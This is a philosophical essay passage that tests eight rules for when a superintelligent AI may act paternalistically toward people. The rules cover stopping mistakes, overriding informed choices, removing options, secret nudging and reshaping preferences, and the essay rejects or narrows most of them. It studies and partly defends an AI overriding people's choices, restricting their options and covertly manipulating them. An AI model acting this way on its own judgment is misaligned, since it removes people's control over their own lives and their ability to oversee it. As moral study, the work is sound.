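The AI may also intervene only if nobody can tell her in time, and it can't meet this requirement by putting off a warning until it is too late. For example, an AI that predicts a bride will be miserable in her marriage must not stop her at the church door. The prediction is a factual claim and may be right, but the AI could have told her months earlier under Rule 1.

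### Rule 3: act for someone who is temporarily impaired

*While illness, injury, drink, panic or something similar prevents a person from reasoning, the AI may do what is needed to keep her from serious harm. It must follow her own settled aims, and it must return control to her when she recovers.*

Mill allowed interference with someone "delirious, or in some such state of excitement or absorption" that he cannot make full use of his judgement. Suppose the climber is on the mountain and severe cold has confused her. She feels hot and starts to take off her jacket. Her choice no longer shows what she wants or expresses anything about her, because it results from the cold. If the AI is forbidden to send a drone to wrap her up and bring her down, she dies for the sake of a choice she had almost no reason to want to make.

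The strongest objection to the rule comes from a person whom the AI wrongly judges to be impaired. She loses more than the man held back from a sound bridge, because the AI may take her protests as further symptoms. Den Hartogh describes how this happens in hospitals, where doctors presume that patients are competent and usually investigate only when a patient refuses the recommended treatment. He defends the practice because he thinks the alternative, examining everybody, would be "paternalistic in the extreme". A superintelligence could easily examine everybody, so it could either assess people constantly or treat disagreement with its advice as grounds for suspicion. Both are bad. It would be better if only signs independent of the person's decision, such as a head injury, slurred speech or a low body temperature, could trigger the rule.

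Den Hartogh also explains why it matters that the impairment is temporary. A patient with dementia whose carers no longer let her cook or spend her own money will feel that they don't respect her wishes, and they can't expect an explanation to change her mind. He says they may be able to justify the interference, but not to her. The climber will be able to understand on Tuesday why the AI intervened on Monday. The AI should have to explain this to her, and should prefer measures it can undo if she shows that it was wrong. She should get control back even if she disagrees with the explanation. Otherwise the AI could keep treating her as impaired after she had warmed up, just because she still disagreed.

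Rule 3 passes with these amendments. It doesn't cover lasting impairments, such as advanced dementia, where nobody can promise to restore control.

### When everyone is ignorant and impaired

Rules 2 and 3 stay narrow only if most people, most of the time, count as neither mistaken nor impaired, which depends on the standard used. For den Hartogh, decision-making competence is the ability to tell the options apart, understand their main consequences, take rough account of probabilities, judge the consequences by one's own values, and act on the result. People have these abilities in different degrees, and he remarks that if we allowed no imperfection, few people would be competent to decide anything. A superintelligence that took its own performance as the standard would judge everyone incompetent.

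| Person | Judged against the AI | Judged against normal human capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A man who hasn't heard that the bridge is unsafe | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| A climber confused by severe cold | Impaired | Impaired |
| A calm climber who has heard the forecast and doubts it | Mistaken and impaired | Neither |
| A careful accountant choosing her own pension | Mistaken and impaired | Neither |

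Under the comparative standard, Rule 3 would let the AI take over the accountant's life permanently, because she would never count as recovered. Soft paternalism would then permit everything that hard paternalism permits.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler, quoted in Hanson's *Future Incompetence* (2009), reached a similar conclusion about humans with enhanced intelligence. People with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on a farm but not in a city, which the majority has arranged to suit itself. The majority then takes away some of their rights in order to protect them. Wikler asks whether enhanced people would be within their rights to do this to the rest of us, and answers "In a word: yes." Hanson offers the case as a test for paternalists, who might not accept rule by future people with much better minds.

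A gap in ability can't be enough to support Wikler's answer. Cholbi imagines a person who is merely competent with money, a novice, and an expert who is in a position to act paternalistically towards both. If the gap alone gave permission, each person's standing to manage their own finances would depend on who else was around. The competent person could take over the novice's finances, the expert could take over both of theirs, and a superintelligence could take over all three.

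*Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares paternalism with political rule by the wise, holds that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge of someone. But taking charge is plausibly justified if that person's competence is low enough and whoever takes charge would do enough better. A superintelligence would nearly always do enough better, so only people's own competence would protect them. Even fairly competent people would lose that protection if a very wide gap between them and the AI could justify taking charge. A contractualist has grounds to reject that justification. The gap matters to the accountant only because the AI could get her a better pension, and she can get most of that benefit by taking its advice.

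The comparative standard also undermines itself. Den Hartogh discusses an argument by the bioethicist Mark Wicclair that a patient who is not competent to refuse a treatment is not competent to accept it either, because she lacks the authority to make that choice at all. If every human is incompetent compared with a superintelligence, nobody can validly accept its help, agree to carry its rescue drone, or ask it to hold her to a promise.

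A person living under the comparative standard can object that she cannot count on making any decision herself. Under a human standard, the strongest objection comes from someone who dies through an ordinary human error that the AI foresaw. Her loss is greater than the first person's, but Rules 1 and 2 prevent many such deaths, and most of the people still at risk have been told of the danger and choose badly anyway. If the AI may ever stop them, it should do so under a rule that openly overrides informed choices in stated circumstances, because calling them all ignorant would hide how far its power goes.

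### Is the human standard arbitrary?

The normalised values that Scanlon finds in moral argument already assume normal foresight and self-control. A threshold set at that level wouldn't move as AI improved. But Scanlon is describing how people argue, and he leaves aside how to justify such standards, which he says is a difficult problem.

A critic could say the human norm is an accident. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* observes that cognitive capacities vary continuously across a population and over each person's life, so "abnormality" may not refer to any natural kind. If humans had evolved to be somewhat cleverer, people who now count as competent would count as impaired. McDonough and Taylor (2021), in *Disabling Intervention*, criticise a related use of the norm in education. Philosophers often justify paternalism towards children by appealing to the children's potential to develop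 the rationality and autonomy considered normal for adults, which excludes students labelled with intellectual disabilities.

These criticisms are good reasons not to base the threshold on the human average, but it can have another basis. Den Hartogh points out that whether a person has *enough* ability is a normative judgement, although how much she has is a matter of fact. A contractualist can make that judgement by asking what someone must be able to do before she has the usual reasons to want her choices respected. Scanlon describes a capacity for "critically reflective, rational self-governance", roughly the ability to weigh reasons, judge one's own conduct and act accordingly. He uses it to explain whom we can blame, but it also suits this threshold, because a person who has it can ask why someone disabled her car and consider the answer.

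This standard isn't defined relative to average human ability, so it wouldn't rise if humans became cleverer. It is also well below the average, so many people with intellectual disabilities would meet it for many decisions. Wikler asks whether guardianship by the enhanced would seem wrong to us only because we would be the ones under it. Anyone who uses this threshold to argue against guardianship by a superintelligence must also apply it to people now under guardianship, and some of them would regain the right to make their own decisions.

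The exact line will still be somewhat arbitrary, as a voting age is, but people have reason to prefer it to a finer scale because it gives them more security. The AI also does not owe them a finer scale. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that a state does not disrespect citizens by failing to base its paternalism on detailed information about each of them. The same seems true of an AI that applies one public standard to millions of people.

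Wikler's example of the farm and the city raises a harder problem. Competence is relative to a task, so people can lose it without changing if the task becomes harder. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* considers whether "superenhanced" beings would have the right to introduce social and political arrangements too sophisticated for ordinary humans to take part in. If AI systems made pensions too complex for any human to understand, the careful accountant would no longer be competent to choose her own. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) argues against Wikler on liberal grounds. It accepts that the competent may restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but argues that an enhanced majority may not do the same to people of normal cognitive ability.

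A contractualist can add that whoever makes a task too hard should first make it manageable again. If the AI can explain the pension in terms the accountant understands, or offer her a simpler one, it should have to do so before judging her incompetent. Her competence then depends on what she can do with help, and she can do a great deal with a superintelligence's help.

Even a fixed human standard of competence could permit hard paternalism if it became stricter as the danger grew. Many bioethicists accept such a sliding scale, under which a patient needs more ability to make a riskier decision. DeMarco (2002) argues against it in *Competence and Paternalism*. Wicclair objects that the same patient could then count as competent if she accepts a treatment and incompetent if she refuses it. Den Hartogh replies that this objection rules out only some versions of the scale, since someone may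 have the authority to choose among three options but not when a much more damaging fourth is added. But he agrees that the sliding scale conceals paternalism. He would rather give up both the threshold and the sharp distinction between hard and soft paternalism, and openly weigh the harm, the person's values, the infringement of her autonomy and her abilities.

For the climber, near-certain death would raise the standard of competence so high that she might fail it with nothing wrong with her. Den Hartogh's open weighing avoids pretending that she is incompetent, but under it she cannot tell beforehand which decisions are hers. Saunders suggests a better use for risk, which is to demand stronger *evidence* of consent when more is at stake. The AI could then take longer to check that the climber has understood the forecast and is not concussed, without requiring her to be wiser than other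 people.

### Rule 4: enforce an earlier request

*If a competent person asks the AI to hold her to a course in certain circumstances, and to ignore her objections when they arise, it may do so.*

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them not to untie him if he begged. Philosophers and psychiatrists call such arrangements Ulysses contracts. A patient with a recurring mental illness may ask her doctors to treat her during the next episode even if she refuses.

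Without the rule, people who know their own weaknesses lose a valuable way of managing them. A gambler might ask the AI to lock his accounts whenever he enters a casino. He isn't mistaken about the odds, and he may be too calm to count as impaired, so Rules 2 and 3 don't apply. Cholbi holds that consent negates paternalism, and the gambler did consent. But by the time the AI acts, he wants his money and can object that it is enforcing a decision he no longer agrees with.

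Scanlon's account of self-governance offers a way to decide which of the gambler's decisions has authority. When a person governs herself, conclusions she reaches at one time bear on her later thinking "unless specifically overruled". At the roulette table, the gambler has usually just stopped attending to his reasons for the request, as he predicted he would, without overruling them.

Now suppose that two years ago, after a friend died on the mountain, the climber asked the AI to disable her car if she ever set out to climb there alone in winter. She has thought about the request often since then, concluded that she made it out of grief, and withdrawn it. When a person reflected properly on both occasions, the later decision should prevail, because she could consider her earlier reasons as well as those she has gained since. She might later be glad the AI had kept her alive, but that is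 a reason to stop any fatal choice, whether or not the person once asked to be stopped.

The AI might reply that it knows the climber better than this. Den Hartogh mentions an unsettled dispute about whether to judge a decision by the person's present values or by the more permanent ones behind her past actions. With forty years of records, the AI could show the climber that she has nearly always been cautious. Her record is useful evidence about whether she is in the state she warned the AI about, but if it settled the question, people could never change.

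People could reasonably reject a rule that made their requests for intervention irrevocable. Mill thought that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery because, as Saunders explains, the seller could defend his right to make the contract only by appealing to the liberty he was giving up. A contractualist can also point to the burden on a woman of sixty who has to live by what she wanted at twenty-five. But a request that she can cancel immediately is useless. Ulysses, for example, would have cancelled his request to stay tied to the mast as soon as he heard the Sirens.

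Rule 4 can be saved by an amendment under which cancelling a request takes effect only after a delay just long enough to outlast the temptation. Ulysses needed to stay tied up until the ship was out of earshot. The gambler might need a day's notice, and the climber perhaps two weeks. The request should specify the circumstances and what the AI may do in them, and it should lapse after a year or so unless the person who made it renews it. She must set the delay when she makes the request, and the AI may not extend it on the grounds that it predicts she will cancel for bad reasons. If the climber gave notice two weeks ago and still wants to go, her old request no longer entitles the AI to touch her car, even if its forecast is the same.

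## Rules for overriding informed choices and steering people unnoticed

Suppose the climber has heard the forecast and checked it against her own knowledge of snow. She is sober and unhurt, and her old request to be stopped has lapsed. Rules 1 to 4 no longer allow the AI to keep her at home. It would need a rule that lets it override informed choices, or one that lets it influence her until she chooses differently.

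### Rule 5: remove a dangerous option for everyone

*If an option often leads to grave harm, the AI may make it unavailable to everyone, including people who understand the danger and want the option anyway.*

A mild case is a car that won't start until the driver fastens her seat belt. The strongest objection to letting the AI fit this lock comes from a driver who hates belts and would rather take the risk. A driver who dies because she was in a hurry one morning and didn't fasten her belt has a much stronger objection to forbidding the lock. The lock also meets Scanlon's four conditions for a paternalistic law. It treats all drivers alike, which Turner counts as an advantage of general laws, because they are less likely to stigmatise anyone than paternalism aimed at particular people.

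Feinberg would not have accepted this as an argument for a criminal law. He thought the state could tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, but that harm to someone who voluntarily risks it is never a good reason to make her conduct a crime. He based this on personal sovereignty. A person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so he must be the one to decide what happens to it when other people's interests are not directly involved. The contractualist test excludes this claim, along with other appeals to rights.

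Arneson argues in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that any right protects an interest, and that infringements can damage the interest a lot or hardly at all. If a gunman shoots someone who is falling from a tall building, he infringes the person's right to life but shortens that life by only a second or two. Similarly, a seat-belt law infringes a right against paternalism far less than a theocracy that prescribes nearly every important choice in a person's life. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to insist on the right when the infringement is slight and the person's own good is at great risk. A contractualist can reach the same verdict on seat belts without mentioning rights, since drivers have only a weak reason to object to wearing one.

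Feinberg tried to justify some apparently paternalistic laws on other grounds, such as a law requiring hikers to wear bright red in the hunting season. He argued that some hikers would otherwise wear brown without thinking, that the public would pay to treat the wounded, and that hunters would suffer from having shot someone. Arneson imagines a case without these effects, in which every hiker knows the danger and carries insurance, and the hunters feel no guilt. He still thinks the law is sensible, because it protects the hikers. A superintelligence could make many activities resemble this imaginary case, since it could inform everyone and make treatment very cheap. Feinberg would then have fewer other grounds for such laws, and the dispute would be about whether people's own good can justify them.

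Arneson also argues that paternalism mainly benefits people who choose badly, and that how well people choose depends largely on genes and upbringing they did not choose. A perfectly prudent person gains nothing from a paternalistic law, except perhaps some time saved on decisions, while a poor chooser may gain a great deal over a lifetime. Since poor choosers also tend to have worse lives, Arneson suspects that opposition to paternalism is an "ideology of the good choosers". We can restate this as a poor chooser's individual objection that she would die under a rule that protects other people's freedom to make choices they would mostly make well anyway.

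Good advice from a superintelligence would help many people who choose poorly to choose well, without removing any of their options. But it wouldn't help people who already know what they should do. Conly begins *Against Autonomy* with Americans who eat too much and save too little, and remarks that exhorting them mostly tells them what they already know. She defends coercion in such cases, but only to help people achieve their own ends. Interference, she writes, must reflect "individuals' actual values, not the values we might like them to have" (quoted in Ben-Moshe, *Internal and External Paternalism*). A person who wants above all to grow old but keeps driving without a seat belt can object, in line with Conly's argument, that a permissive rule leaves her to defeat her own purposes.

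Peter de Marneffe, who also defends some paternalistic laws, accepts that self-sovereignty matters but denies that respecting it requires a general ban on paternalism. He connects self-sovereignty with important forms of control over one's mind and body. Choosing to use drugs involves such control, so a law that reduces opportunities to use them needs a stronger justification than a seat-belt law. In contractualist terms, a person's objection to losing an option is stronger the more control over her mind and body she loses with it.

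By that measure, closing the mountain every winter is much harder to justify than the seat-belt lock. The devoted climber loses what she most wants to do with her body to keep someone less careful safe. The AI would also have to justify the closure to climbers it knows to be safe.

The AI might also keep removing options indefinitely. Suppose each year it removes the leisure activity that kills the most people per hour. Solo winter climbing might go first, then free diving and motorcycling. After thirty years it might reach swimming in lakes, and each removal would seem no worse than the last. The threshold must therefore be a fixed level of danger, and the AI must count the options it has already taken away as part of the burden of removing another.

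Rule 5 passes for options like driving without a belt, where even the person who most wants the option loses little. Where an option matters more to some people, the AI should exempt any competent adult who asks on a day when she isn't about to use the exemption. The hurried driver will not have asked, so the lock still protects her. The AI must not decide who deserves an exemption, because that would rank people by competence. Milder measures may also be enough. For example, a state can require mountaineers to buy insurance instead of forcibly stopping them.

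### Rule 6: override an informed and settled choice

*If a competent adult has made an informed, settled choice that will almost certainly kill her, or cost her something else she can never get back, the AI may prevent her from carrying it out.*

The words "something else she can never get back" cover far too much. Having a child is irreversible, and so is waiting until it is too late to have one. A person may lose something permanently by leaving a religious order, selling the family farm or giving a kidney to her brother. If the AI could override these choices whenever it foresaw a serious loss, people could not count on being able to make the decisions that matter most to them. To have a chance of escaping reasonable rejection, the rule must be limited to death and losses of similar gravity, such as permanent brain damage.

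The best case for this narrower rule is Arneson's example of the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has lost a job, a girlfriend, or a rabbit that someone else adopted first, and he wants to kill himself to express his disappointment. He is not mentally ill. He knows he would get over it, but at the moment he doesn't care. Feinberg, who called a similar case a "litmus test" for telling a paternalist from a liberal, had to accept that Tom has a right to kill himself. Arneson thinks a theory with this implication has gone badly wrong.

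Arneson argues that Tom may not kill himself because people have a duty to make something worthwhile of their lives. A contractualist can't start from that duty, but Tom's own reasons are enough to justify stopping him. He loses perhaps fifty years of life if others leave him alone, and the chance to express a feeling he expects to pass if they stop him. His reason for wanting protection is therefore far stronger than his reason for wanting to decide.

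Feinberg could reply that this gives Tom's future self authority over his present one. In Arneson's account of Feinberg's view, a young person who voluntarily takes up smoking to look stylish has authority over her own future, even if she knows that most older smokers regret it, so nobody may stop her merely because she would later approve. A contractualist cannot simply assume this authority, but people do have reasons to want it. Without it, an adult who wanted to do something deadly would have to win an argument with a superintelligence about her own good, and she could lose even if she were right about what mattered to her.

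This reason is much stronger for the climber than for Tom. Arneson's principle about slight infringements doesn't settle her case, because stopping her is a serious infringement. *Principles of Paternalism* (2009) proposes a different limit, that paternalism is justified only if its motivation is compatible with all conceptions of the good life. Keeping people alive usually seems to meet this condition, since people must be alive to carry out most plans. But if the climber thinks a small chance of this ascent is worth more than another forty years without it, the AI's motivation conflicts with her conception of a good life.

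#### Whose standard makes the choice a mistake?

Ben-Moshe separates cases like Tom's from cases like the climber's by asking what makes a person's judgement mistaken. In one of his examples, a riding accident leaves Mr. R., a father of three, paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator for life. A few days later, with full capacity to decide, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, because she and the children mattered most to him. An intern proposes refusing his request for now, arguing that he isn't himself. Ben-Moshe contrasts this with a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness against her will because society thinks her religious beliefs are mistaken.

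The intern appeals to a standard made up of Mr. R.'s own judgements, either those he has long lived by or those he would reach with more imagination and consistency. Ben-Moshe calls this *internal* paternalism. The doctor's standard comes from outside the patient, so his paternalism is *external*. Paternalism can also be internal or external in a second sense, depending on whether the person could come to recognise the standard's authority by deliberating. If she could recognise it only after a non-rational conversion or a blow to the head, the paternalism is external in this sense, even if the standard consists of her own deeper values. Ben-Moshe thinks paternalism is easiest to justify when it is internal in both senses.

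Someone who stops Tom applies an internal standard, because Tom already knows that he will get over his disappointment. Someone who stops a climber who wants above all to come home but doesn't believe the forecast applies one too. Conly's defence of coercion would also cover this climber, since her choice would defeat her own aim. But if another climber understands the forecast, has always cared more about the mountains than about growing old, and still does after long reflection, the AI can call her mistaken only by an external standard.

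A contractualist has grounds for caring whether the standard is internal or external. Under an internal standard, the person left to die can cite reasons she would recognise as her own, and the person stopped loses something she would not have wanted on reflection. The person stopped under an external standard must live by someone else's judgement of what her life is for.

However, the distinction gives a superintelligence too much discretion. Ben-Moshe admits that a person's true values are often hard to identify, and that a paternalist may project his own onto her. The phrase "could come to recognise" allows even more discretion. With enough time, a superintelligence might find a sequence of arguments that would lead the climber to almost any conclusion, and then claim that she could have reached it by deliberating. The standard should therefore be what she would accept after thinking for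 herself, with the facts and some time, and the best way to find out is to let her do this.

#### A delay instead of a veto

Rule 6 can be amended so that the AI may only delay a fatal choice, for a fixed time that people know in advance. Two weeks might be enough for most cases. During the delay, the AI may inform the person and answer questions, but may not weaken her ability to think. Ben-Moshe accepts similar limits. The intern should do no more to intervene than leave the ventilator connected. She should keep explaining her grounds to people who can hold her accountable, and concede once Mr. R. has talked it through over a long period and still wants to die.

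Tom would probably lose interest in dying before the delay ended. The delay would also help the climber who doesn't believe the forecast. The AI could predict which nearby slopes would avalanche during those two weeks, and she could watch them. If its first twelve predictions all came true, she would have good evidence that the thirteenth, about her own descent, was right too.

The delay should not apply to someone who has already had that time. If the climber has known the forecast for a month, another two weeks would add nothing. The AI also should not start a new delay each time she changes her route, since repeated delays could amount to a veto. The delay must also be shorter, or absent, where waiting is itself a grave harm. Arneson describes a dying patient whose pain no drug can relieve and who can do nothing more than a few crosswords. For him, two extra weeks of life may be worse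 than none.

Some people will still go to their deaths after the delay, including the climber who understands what she is doing and perhaps another who watched twelve correct predictions and put them down to luck. The second climber has a strong objection to the amended rule, because a veto would have saved her from a mistake by her own standards. A contractualist who thinks no loss to a survivor can compare with death will prefer the veto for her sake.

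The main argument against the veto is that blocking a settled choice once does not end it. If the AI disables the climber's car, she can take the bus, and if it stops the bus, she can try again next winter. To save her, the AI would have to guard her for as long as she wanted to go, perhaps for the rest of her life, and she would know it. The veto therefore burdens people with settled choices most. Tom needs only a short stop, which the delay provides.

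The climber therefore has a much stronger objection to a veto than to one cancelled climb. She would lose the activity she has built her life around, live under permanent supervision, and have no way to end it except by changing her mind. It is also hard to say that others failed to protect her if she chose to go after the AI had given her every kind of help short of overruling her. On balance, Rule 6 fails as a veto but passes as a delay. The AI may keep her off the mountain for two weeks if the plan is new, but it must then let her go.

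### Rule 7: steer people without telling them

*The AI may use defaults, the order of options and the framing of information to steer people towards better choices, without telling them that it is doing so.*

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call influences of this kind nudges. In their standard example, a cafeteria manager puts the salad where customers will see it before the burgers. More of them then eat salad, though anyone can still have a burger. Framing also affects choices. *Nudging for Liberals* (Moles 2015) reports that even experienced doctors are more likely to choose a treatment when told that it will save 200 of 600 people than when told that 400 of the 600 will die.

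Sunstein and Thaler argue that such influence is inevitable, since the food has to be arranged somehow, and that it might as well do people good. Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, accepts that governments can't avoid influencing choices but denies that this justifies paternalism. Exerting an unavoidable influence can't be wrong in itself, but it doesn't follow that the influence should aim at the good of the person influenced. A government could use it for other goals, such as preventing harm to others. Similarly, an AI that has to list expeditions in some order could list them by date, and it could tell the doctors both how many patients will live and how many will die.

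The benefits of Rule 7 can still be large. Someone who would have died at 60 of a bad diet may live to 80 because the AI moved the salad, and she gives up nothing that she notices. The strongest objection comes from someone who would have chosen differently without the influence and would have minded it if she had known. The strength of her objection depends on how easily she could have resisted.

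Moles makes easy resistance part of his definition of a nudge. He follows the philosopher Yashar Saghai, who holds that a person can easily resist an influence if she can become aware of it, can inhibit the response it triggers, and is not in a situation that undermines these abilities. Requiring easy resistance protects people with unusual values. Suppose Robin is a hedonist who thinks the pleasure of smoking is worth the risk, and never regrets it, even when he gets cancer. Betty wishes she didn't smoke but values the struggle against temptation, although she usually loses. A ban would override both of them, but they could easily ignore a nudge.

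A superintelligence could easily design nudges that people rarely resist. The cafeteria manager has one counter for all her customers, so she can only make them more likely on average to choose salad. The AI could give each person the wording, order and moment most likely to work on her. If it learned that the climber always puts off a trip when an old friend suggests dinner, it could mention her to the friend every time she started packing. She would be free to say no each time but would almost never do so. Since the AI does not tell her what it is doing, she would have little chance of becoming aware of the nudge, and awareness is the first condition for resisting it.

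Moles's defence of nudging against the charge of disrespect also works less well for an AI. In one of his examples, Ana takes Karl's phone before they go drinking, because she expects him to make calls he will regret, but keeps her own. This implies that he has less self-control than she does. She would not imply this if she left both phones at home. Moles thinks that a government can nudge people without making such a comparison, since officials have the same biases as everyone else. A superintelligence would be more like Ana when she takes only Karl's phone. It could say that it is judging a weakness all humans share, which singles nobody out, but this would not be true of a nudge designed for one person.

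Moles discusses two ways in which a nudge may be manipulative or close to it. Some nudges make a person reason worse, as when a label discourages people from eating potatoes by warning that they contain L-ascorbic acid, which is vitamin C. Others exploit an existing weakness, which Moles calls cognitive opportunism, as when a salesman approaches someone because she is too tired to think. The customer may end up with a good product, but Moles denies that leaving someone no worse off is enough. He adapts an example in which a man could pull a drowning child out of a lake by hand, getting only his shirt wet, but instead drags him out with a claw hammer through the eye. The child is better off than if he had drowned, but the man could have saved him without the injury.

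The example applies more to a superintelligence than to a government. A government often nudges people because it can't explain pensions to each of them individually. The AI can explain things to each person, so it rarely needs to exploit a weakness to help. Some nudges don't exploit a weakness. Printing the sugar content of food in bold type draws attention to a reason people already have, and Moles sees this as improving their deliberation.

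Rule 7 therefore fails because of its last clause. It passes if the AI tells people which kinds of steering it uses and lets them look up any instance and switch the steering off. The AI need not announce every nudge, which would be tiresome. It should use the same arrangements for everyone, unless a person asks for something designed for her. For instance, someone who keeps failing to live by her religion could ask the AI to make temptation less prominent. That nudge helps her act on her own convictions, and she knows about it.

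### Rule 8: shape people's preferences so that they later approve

*The AI may change what people want, if they will then want what is better for them and will approve of the change.*

An AI that followed this rule could keep the climber at home without disabling her car. Over a few years, it could interest her in gardening, introduce her to people who find mountaineering childish, and let her enthusiasm fade. She would then stay home because she preferred to, and she would thank the AI if someone told her what it had done.

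#### Why some shaping is unavoidable

Kniess argues that nobody who designs a social environment can avoid influencing people's preferences. People take a default as advice, or as a sign of what most others choose. They try the default option and come to like it, and mere exposure makes many things more attractive. One cafeteria lunch won't change anyone's love of burgers, but if every cafeteria hides the burgers for thirty years, some people will grow up without learning to love them.

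This is a problem for Sunstein and Thaler, who want to help people achieve their own ends without choosing those ends for them. If the unavoidability of influence justifies steering people's choices, it should also justify steering their preferences. Sunstein and Thaler must either accept this or give up one of their main arguments. They can't solve this problem by saying that the AI or the government should do whatever makes people better off by their own standards, because the intervention helps determine those standards.

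Kniess bases his own solution on primary goods, such as health and wealth, which Rawls's choosers behind the veil of ignorance want because they are useful for almost any plan of life. In his view, those who design the environment should shape *malleable* preferences, which depend on the environment in which people form them, to improve people's shares of primary goods. Designers should be guided by *robust* preferences, which people do not easily change, on two conditions. The preferences must not undermine fair social arrangements, and helping people satisfy them must not shape future preferences in ways that reduce people's shares of primary goods.

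Suppose most people in a society prefer an unhealthy diet but sometimes fail to follow it. The government could help them eat what they want, but this would reinforce the culture that gives the next generation the same taste. Kniess thinks the government should not do this, even if everyone alive would welcome the help.

Primary goods can conflict. For example, a rule that protects workers' health may reduce their wages. Everyone has reason to want both, and Rawls's choosers can't say how much of one to give up for the other. Kniess therefore leaves these trade-offs to democratic deliberation among real citizens. He admits that this may look circular, because the environment citizens are voting on has partly shaped their preferences. He answers that free discussion also changes preferences, and that it treats people as equals in a way that expert decisions do not.

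#### What happens when the shaper is a superintelligence

A contractualist can use much of this, since primary goods resemble generic reasons. But the distinction between malleable and robust preferences depends on what the environment can change, and a superintelligence could change almost anything. If "malleable" meant "possible to change", even the climber's forty-year love of mountains would count as malleable, and the AI could replace it with something safer. Her preference should count as robust because she has formed it and lives by it, even if the AI could easily change it.

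Children have not yet formed such preferences. If the AI aimed only at health and long life, it would have reason to bring up a generation in which nobody thought of climbing a mountain in winter. Although no one would feel deprived, this would interfere with recognition, the power that Cholbi thinks people have most reason to protect. If the children knew, they could object that they had lost the chance to find out what they cared about. An AI that shapes children's preferences should therefore leave them aware of a wide range of ends, including some that it thinks unwise.

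Democratic deliberation also needs protection. If the AI has already shaped what citizens want, they will vote for the environment it has given them. Kniess's answer to the charge of circularity depends on free discussion, so the AI would have to stay out of discussions about its own influence, except to supply facts people could check.

#### Why later approval cannot justify the change

The climber's gratitude does not settle the matter, even though she knows both lives and prefers the second, because the intervention may have shaped that preference. Sunstein himself saw this difficulty, and Kniess quotes him as saying that choice architects "might be engineering the very judgment from which they are claiming authority".

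Approval usually counts as evidence that an intervention helped, because people who have been helped are more likely to approve than people who have been harmed. Suppose that 70% of the AI's interventions help and 30% harm. If the AI doesn't alter people's judgement, perhaps 90% of those it helps will approve afterwards, and 20% of those it harms. Someone who approves then has a 91% chance of having been helped (0.63 divided by 0.69). Now suppose that the intervention also makes 99% of people approve, whether it helped them or not. The chance that someone who approves has been helped is still 70%, the same as before she was asked, so her approval is no evidence that the intervention helped her.

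If the AI already knows that it is helping her, it doesn't need her approval as evidence. But it then has to justify the change by the benefit alone, and her earlier objection counts in full.

Her later approval can't count as retroactive consent either. The AI turned the mountaineer into a gardener who thanks it, but it could just as easily have turned a contented gardener into a mountaineer who thanked it. If approval justified the first change, it would justify any change that ended in gratitude, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer one change to another.

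The climber's objection still holds after the AI changes her values, because the contractualist test does not depend on what she accepts. An AI that makes people approve only produces more people like Suikkanen's modest ones. Before the change, the climber had reason to want to keep her ends until she herself found reasons to give them up. Afterwards she no longer objects, but only because the AI has removed the values she would have based her objection on.

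Teachers and parents also produce some of the approval they later receive. A girl whose parents made her practise the piano may be glad of it at thirty, partly because the practice gave her a love of music. Her approval still has some weight, because she could have ended up hating the piano, as many children do, and she can consider whether the hours were worth it. Later approval counts to the extent that the person could have withheld it if things had gone badly. Ben-Moshe's contrast between deliberation and non-rational conversion supports the same conclusion. The climber's approval is her own if she hears an argument for gardening, weighs it against what she already cares about and changes her mind, but not if her enthusiasm for climbing fades because the AI has arranged who she spends time with.

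Someone could reasonably reject Rule 8, and its approval clause is the worst part. An acceptable replacement would cover only unavoidable shaping of preferences. It would allow the AI to favour goods that are useful in many different kinds of lives, within priorities that people had set in open discussion, but not to target a preference that someone had already formed unless she asked it to.

### Verdicts on the eight rules

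The third column gives the strongest objection to each rule as first stated, which the saving condition is meant to answer.

| Rule | Verdict | Decisive objection | Saving condition | How contested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Warn and inform | Passes if amended | Constant warnings burden and insult people | Serious dangers only, one warning unless the facts change, and none once she asks the AI to stop | Little |
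| 2. Stop a factual mistake | Passes if amended | The AI could hold anyone who still disagrees with it | The stop ends when the AI has told her, whether or not she is convinced | Little |
| 3. Act for the temporarily impaired | Passes if amended | The AI may misjudge her and treat her protests as symptoms | Signs independent of her decision, a human standard of competence, and control returned on recovery | Little about clear cases, more about the threshold |
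| 4. Enforce an earlier request | Passes if amended | She may have to live by a decision she has reconsidered | She can cancel after a delay she set herself, and the request expires | Moderately |
| 5. Remove an option for everyone | Passes for mild cases | People who value the option lose it to protect others | A fixed danger threshold, a limit on the total, and exemptions on request where the option matters | Moderately, since Feinberg rejects the paternalistic reason for criminal laws |
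| 6. Override an informed, settled choice | Fails as a veto, passes as a delay | She loses what she has built her life around and lives under permanent guard | Near-certain death or a loss of similar gravity, and one short, fixed delay | Heavily |
| 7. Steer people without telling them | Fails if secret, passes if open | She cannot resist an influence she doesn't know about | Public methods, records she can inspect, and an off switch | Moderately |
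| 8. Shape preferences to win approval | Fails | The AI removes the values on which she would base her objection | Only unavoidable shaping, with many ends in view and priorities set in open discussion | Little about manufactured approval, heavily about what shaping remains permissible |

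## Whether a superintelligence and humans can share one morality of justification

All eight verdicts assume that the superintelligence owes the climber a justification. That is open to doubt, because some philosophers think duties of justice hold only among people who can help or threaten one another, and the climber has nothing the superintelligence needs and no way of hurting it.

### Justice towards people who cannot resist

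In the eighteenth century, David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. He held that rules of justice are useful only under certain conditions, which Rawls later called the circumstances of justice. One of these is a rough equality of power. Next to a superintelligence, humans would be like Hume's weak creatures. By Hume's account, the superintelligence could keep the climber comfortable and off the mountain for the rest of her life, and she could not accuse it of injustice as long as it was gentle.

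The contractarian David Gauthier reaches a similar result through bargaining. As Suikkanen explains, Gauthier's rational agents try to satisfy their own preferences, and they keep agreements because nobody makes agreements with a known cheat. Each party starts from u\*, which is what it gets from its own contribution, and claims u#, which is its contribution plus the whole surplus from cooperating. A party that ends up with u makes a relative concession of (u# − u)/(u# − u\*). Rational parties choose terms that make the largest relative concession as small as possible.

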